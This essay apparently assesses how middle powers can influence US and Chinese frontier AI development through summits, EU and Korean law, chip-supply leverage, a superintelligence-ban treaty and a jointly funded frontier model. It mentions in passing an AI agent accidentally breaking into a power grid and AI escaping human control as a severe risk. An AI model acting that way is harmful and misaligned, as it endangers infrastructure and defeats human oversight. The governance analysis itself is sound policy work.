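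The companies' interests are difficult to separate from the middle powers' influence, because companies and middle powers have asked for many of the same things. At the Security Council in 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states verify what frontier models can do. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both sets of proposals. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

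American companies can take such requests straight to the White House more easily than middle powers can. If the United States adopts common evaluation standards, the companies will have had more influence over the details than middle powers, though they may have picked up some of the ideas at summits. Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). A company gives up little by making such statements, and they may help it win government support for rules it can accept.

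Rivalry explains why the great powers refuse rules that would slow their developers but accept a channel for warning each other. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent likewise argued that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A rule that slows developers seems to help the other side if nobody can check that both are following it. A warning channel is useful to both sides because, if an AI agent from one country accidentally breaks into the other's power grid, both governments benefit from knowing that it was not an attack. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

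The United States and China also compete for followers, the former with its pro-growth statement and the latter with its new organisation. Many members of the American supply-chain group wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought the Shenzhen gathering had raised Xi's standing as a statesman, while Trump had gained little from the year's three meetings. This competition gives middle powers some attention from both sides, but it also gives governments that dislike a safety declaration an easy alternative to sign.

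### A verdict for each step

The last column grades how much of the change the middle powers probably caused, whether or not the change lasted.

| Step | United States | China | Middle-power influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends | Yes, at varying rank | Yes, at varying rank | Strong |
| Signs | Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi | Bletchley, Paris 2025 and New Delhi | Moderate at Bletchley, weak since |
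| Repeats the language | Dropped much of it in 2025; "testing" and "human judgment" returned in 2026 | Yes, but used much of it before 2023 | Weak |
| Builds an institution | Founded an institute in 2023, renamed it in 2025 and kept it | Founded an association in 2025; is setting up a global body | Moderate |
| Binds its own companies | Reporting duty until January 2025; since then voluntary access and orders over single models | Yes, mainly on content and stability | Weak |
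| Accepts outside checks | No | No | None |

Attendance gets the highest grade because most of these meetings would not have happened without their hosts. The Security Council would have met anyway, but South Korea and France chose to use their presidencies to discuss AI. Bletchley is the only meeting that gets a moderate grade for signing, because Britain persuaded the United States and China to endorse a text about catastrophic risk when neither had to attend.

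Institutions count for more than signatures because they have staff and keep working after ministers leave. The American institute continued under a president who rejected the ideas behind it, though perhaps only because testing models also serves national security and competition with China. The Chinese association has fewer results to show, but its form and its launch in Paris connect it to the summits more directly than anything else China has done.

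A more generous assessment could raise the grade for binding companies by counting California's law, since Seoul had helped make safety frameworks common. But that is a state law, and the federal government has tried to limit such laws. The grade could also rise if the Chinese rules that cite the same risk categories as the International AI Safety Report turn out to require tests for dangerous capabilities.

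The grade for outside checks is low because neither the US government nor China has promised any foreign state access to a model, a data centre or a test result. Britain's institute tests American models before release, but only because the companies allow it, and they can stop, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The exchange that Bessent described covers only methods of testing, which each side would apply to its own models. A first real check could be small. For example, both governments could run the same test on a model that anyone can download and compare their results.

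## Would law or supply-chain pressure work better than persuasion?

Summits have not persuaded the United States or China to let another state check what their developers do. Middle powers could instead pass laws that foreign developers must obey, or withhold the machines and materials that the AI industry needs. They could also stop trying to influence development abroad and prepare their own societies for whatever the two great powers build.

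### Leicht's case for giving up on outside influence

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht urged AI safety advocates to stop trying to influence development abroad. He shares their worry about advanced AI but rejects their plan to use middle powers to change what American and Chinese developers do.

He argues first that legal pressure doesn't work. The EU's AI Act is unpopular, the EU has delayed its enforcement several times, and it reflects what legislators believed about AI in 2023. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is a good tool. But if a rule seriously burdened a developer, he expects the developer would ask the US government for help and the EU would give way. He thinks even less of the United Nations, which cannot act on an issue when a major power objects.

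Leicht also thinks outside pressure is getting harder to apply. Foreign rules for American technology companies worked best when mid-level officials negotiated them with little public attention. Presidents and voters now watch both AI and technology regulation, so any new foreign rule meets resistance early.

This argument is stronger for governments than for companies. A developer can grant a foreign request that its own government would refuse, and several large American companies published safety frameworks around the Seoul deadline while the US government was hostile to safety rules. The change in what those companies published is clearer than any change in how they trained models, so the example only partly answers Leicht.

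The declarations of September and November 2026 weaken one part of his case. He described middle-power leaders as too preoccupied with national interests to pursue a global mission, yet 24 states signed at least one text about models that companies mostly build elsewhere. Public attention seems to have helped, since the leaders acted after widely reported incidents and warnings. But neither great power signed, and there is no public evidence that a developer has changed its training or testing because of either text. Signing also carried very little risk, so it is weak evidence of what these governments would risk in a dispute with Washington.

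Leicht also argues that outside pressure damages the safety cause in America. He writes that advocates there often have to deny that they want to import European or internationalist rules. When campaigners announce that a foreign law or treaty is meant to constrain the United States, they make American officials more determined to resist the next one. Advocates in middle powers lose influence too, because they ask their governments to use scarce bargaining power to secure a benefit for the whole world.

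He offers no poll, vote or failed bill to show how large this damage is, and the Trump administration had other reasons to reject global governance. In a speech, *The Future of Multilateralism* (2026), the former British foreign secretary William Hague pointed out that the administration had left more than 60 international bodies. It would probably have rejected global rules on AI however quietly their supporters had worked. It also kept the government's testing centre and made agreements with more developers, so AI safety's association with other countries did not deter it from testing. That association may have discouraged it from using the word "safety", which fits Leicht's account.

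Finally, Leicht wants advocates to work on how middle powers use AI and defend themselves against it. Criminals may attack rich countries whose governments have prepared badly. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, a middle power will struggle to tax those companies and compensate the workers. Countries that feel threatened could start wars, or use their hold over the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development. Leicht and Ball (2026) add in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

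He makes a good case that this work is neglected, but a weaker one that it should replace attempts at influence. The trade-off he describes applies mainly to the safety movement, which has few people and funders. A government can more easily do both, since a summit is cheap and diplomats are not the people who secure hospitals. Resilience also depends on influence over developers. A cyber agency can fix a flaw before attackers exploit it only if somebody warns it in time. In 2026, governments had to ask Anthropic for early access to Mythos.

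The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* takes the opposite view from Leicht's, arguing that it now falls to middle powers to build international safety frameworks because the two superpowers have chosen national advantage over cooperation. That gives middle powers a reason to try, but it isn't evidence that they can succeed. Leicht does allow that countries might one day influence AI's development if they first become strong in it.

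### Why AI rules may travel less well than privacy rules

Much of the hope for law rests on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt the systems that store personal data and record consent, and after paying for that, they had little reason to run a second, laxer system for other countries.

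Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument, which they credit to Christoph (2026), that AI companies can sell one model everywhere with different paperwork. Building the model is the expensive part, and giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum adds little cost. Schwab and colleagues also cite a reply by Iradukunda (2025), who notes that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that companies which sign the code will follow it worldwide, because making a different model for each market would be too expensive.

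Both arguments can be right, because they fit different duties:

| Duty | Can a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Publishing documents or reporting to the EU | Yes, easily |
| Filtering a model's answers | Yes, by switching the filter on only for European users |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, since the company learns the result once and for all |
| Retraining a model to make it safer | Only by maintaining two models |
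| Protecting the model from theft | No, since a thief can use a stolen copy anywhere |

The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for the duties that matter most for severe risks. But a company can release a model late in Europe, or not at all. A strict rule then protects Europeans from that model without changing what the company does elsewhere.

The code binds only the companies that sign it. Under the AI Act, companies get a legal presumption of compliance only by following official technical standards, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The act itself is binding, and it requires providers of the most powerful models to test them against attack and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which can supervise and fine those providers. Leicht wrote before the office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. If the EU fined an American developer and held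 firm when the White House objected, that would be strong evidence against his prediction.

EU rules can also spread when other parliaments copy them, but this has rarely happened with the rules for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found that legislators outside South Korea had borrowed the AI Act's category of high-risk uses but not its category for general-purpose models. Chile's government modelled a bill closely on the act, but two Chilean experts did not expect the bill to advance in its present form. Reviewers attributed the near-absence of national rules in Switzerland to the country's reliance on the reach of EU law.

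### Twenty sets of rules, few of them binding

Most middle powers have barely tried to regulate developers. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) as of 30 July 2026. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 provisions on general-purpose AI. Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas below, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

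| Area | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing severe risks | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluating models and checking claims | 136 provisions | Only six are in binding law, and 90 involve companies or agencies assessing themselves |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 127 prohibitions, 90 of them on uses and 24 on capabilities | 56% don't say who would notice a breach |
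| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | Outside the EU, no provider has a binding duty to report |

The most serious dangers get the least attention. Only one prohibition covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers cyber attacks. Only two documents, the EU's code and a British description of testing methods, call for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

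Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty for model developers. But in their detailed findings, they also list an article of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to whoever built the model. If that article counts, two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty.

Schwab and colleagues based the mapping's categories partly on the EU's own act, which helps the EU look complete. They left out defence, and they studied what the rules require but not whether anyone complies. That second omission matters in Japan, where an expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's government also requires tests of the generative AI it buys. Governments without an AI law can set similar conditions, but only for companies that want to sell to them.

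These findings make it harder to conclude from the EU's troubles that law fails in general. But the lack of attempts may support Leicht if governments are holding back because they fear American retaliation or lost investment. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would impose binding duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

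South Korea has gone further than any other country in the sample. Schwab and colleagues call it the only jurisdiction to have legislated binding obligations on providers of general-purpose AI "of its own accord", since the obligations in France and Germany come from EU law. South Korea's AI Basic Act (which they translate as the Framework Act) took effect in January 2026, along with a decree that fills in the details.

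The decree sets a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, and the authorities can also designate systems that the rules should cover. Companies that develop models and companies that build products on them must assess and manage the risks of their systems.

The act names neither biological weapons nor escape from human control, the two severe risks that ministers picked out in Seoul. According to Schwab and colleagues, it deals with risks to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. It also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Korean financial companies have one under separate, voluntary guidelines. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a notice that might partly fill the gap for the most powerful systems. The act exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and the decree determines what that covers.

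The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about $22,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would not change the plans of OpenAI or Google, so the law will influence them mainly if they want good relations with Korean officials and customers. The Seoul summit relied on much the same motive.

### Chip equipment and the coalition to stop superintelligence

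Some middle powers supply things that American AI companies cannot easily replace. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists the machines that print circuits onto chips, precision optics, silicon wafers and the fast memory that AI processors use. These come largely from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Withholding these goods would mainly reduce the supply of chips in later years, because chip factories already have machines and existing data centres would keep running. The United States could retaliate within days by cutting off processors, cloud services or AI models. American export rules also cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Brookings therefore advises against using these supplies as leverage and sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.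 Leicht agrees that the leverage is real but thinks using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal".

Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI want middle powers to use it anyway. They propose a treaty to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. It would work in stages:

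1. The treaty takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. If an outside country pursues more dangerous research, members respond together with tighter controls, then sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
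4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The thresholds protect the first countries to sign, because they give up almost nothing until the group is large. Acting together would also spread any retaliation across the members. But the population threshold is hard to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 9% of the world's people, so the treaty would need India or several other very populous countries.

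The bigger problem is keeping members in. Washington would not have to defeat the whole coalition if it could buy off a few important members. A government has reason to stay only if

*p* × *B* > *c* + *d*

*p* is how much a member's departure would reduce the coalition's chance of preventing a disaster, *B* is what that country would save if the coalition succeeded, *c* is the cost of sanctions and retaliation, and *d* is whatever the United States offers it to leave. For most members *p* is tiny, because the coalition could manage without them. It is much larger for the Netherlands or South Korea, but the United States would also offer them the most. Heavy penalties for leaving would help keep members in, but would also discourage governments from joining.

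Leicht says the proposal is honest about what it would take to stop a superpower, but calls it an "outright impossible sell". The self-defence clause makes it even harder to sell, because states with much weaker armed forces would have to threaten two nuclear powers. Supply-chain pressure could achieve far more than a declaration, but hardly any government would accept the consequences of using it.

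### The pull of Pax Silica

Washington has already recruited many of the states that such a coalition would need. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, which covers minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. According to Brookings, the EU joined in late June 2026, after France initially opposed the move. Members have their own reasons to belong, since they get help resisting Chinese pressure on their supplies.

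The United States may also want countries that sign Pax Silica to stay out of rival groups. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity. According to the draft, a country that signs Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was China's new AI organisation. Kazakhstan had joined it and also signed Pax Silica. But the draft didn't name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could cover a project involving only middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

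Restricting exports to American chip companies would certainly count as such a conflict, but signing a declaration on AI safety probably would not, since it creates no rival supply chain. Brookings recommends that middle powers stay in Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's and build their own capacity alongside it, especially in models, data and public purchasing. That would give them more choice of suppliers, but little power over how American companies train their models.

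### A shared frontier model for $500 billion

Middle powers could also become developers themselves. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Days later, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that it would cost a group of democracies roughly $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model together.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
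| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the work | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says his figures show only the order of magnitude, and some are imprecise. For example, he budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives they would cost less than $5 billion. Such errors hardly affect the total because chips make up most of it.

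For comparison, Brookings expects five American technology companies to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The EU plans to fund up to seven large AI computing centres with up to €10 billion of public money and, it hopes, at least €20 billion from private investors.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Members would commit most of their money in advance and could not take it back if they left. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the members would restrict supplies of the equipment and materials that American chip companies need. This threat is more believable than the one in the superintelligence treaty, because the members would only be asking the United States to keep selling them chips.

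He ends by predicting that none of this will happen. A short reply by guywj in *The Future's Not Set* praises the essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more hopeful, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The research group Forethought doesn't recommend the attempt and would rather middle powers secure access to American models and build factories, robots and chips.

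Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* suggests a cheaper project, a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. Leicht objects that a slightly weaker model is no substitute for the best ones if Washington denies allies access to them, and is hardly worth its cost if allies can buy that access.

The outcome fell between those two cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after less than three weeks, and access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). If access is usually available but sometimes interrupted, a weaker model is useful as insurance.

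Neither project would necessarily make AI safer. A coalition with its own frontier model could show that a strictly tested model can still perform well, and it would have a stronger claim to join negotiations between Washington and Beijing. But it would be another competitor, and any agreement to slow down would have to include it. Governments that had spent $500 billion to catch up would find it hard to stop just as they succeeded.

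### Preparing for a crisis

Law and economic pressure face the same American and Chinese resistance as persuasion. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that better-designed summits cannot overcome this resistance. The United States wants to shield its AI industry from regulation, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods. Rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis that makes refusing to cooperate worse than cooperating.

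Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from earlier disasters that a crisis leads to better rules when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist. Governments agreed on international nuclear safety norms after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and on new banking rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 led them to strengthen national cyber agencies. During COVID-19, by contrast, governments improvised and their response was disjointed.

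These examples don't show how often a crisis leads to cooperation, since many other crises may not have. Governments can also react to a crisis by protecting themselves at other countries' expense, as the United States did with its June order against Anthropic. And the first AI crisis large enough to change minds could be impossible to recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they acknowledge that past ones have not reliably produced good rules.

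The incidents of July 2026, four months after the paper appeared, were a small test of its thesis. The United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other, but neither accepted common rules. That outcome fits the thesis if the incidents were too minor to change the politics, but it also fits Leicht's view that Washington will not let other countries dictate its AI policy even when the public is alarmed.

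The incidents do support the advice to prepare. Leaders had no agreed danger thresholds to adopt in the autumn of 2026, because governments had never finished the proposals they promised in Seoul. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend several kinds of preparation that middle powers could begin without American or Chinese consent:

- Diplomats can draft treaty sections in advance, including limits that no developer may cross.
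- Governments can give their safety institutes money and a formal role in emergencies, and decide beforehand what would trigger it.
- Engineers can develop ways to shut models down and distribute fixes quickly.
- Officials and scientists can maintain private contacts with their counterparts in rival countries.

Verification needs the most work. Hague argues that agreements on technology with military uses are harmful without inspections, because honest states restrict themselves while others cheat. China objects that inspectors would see its secrets. Schwab and colleagues mention research on hardware and cryptographic methods that could confirm how much computing power a developer had used without revealing the model. If middle powers funded that research now, negotiators might have an answer to both objections when a crisis came.
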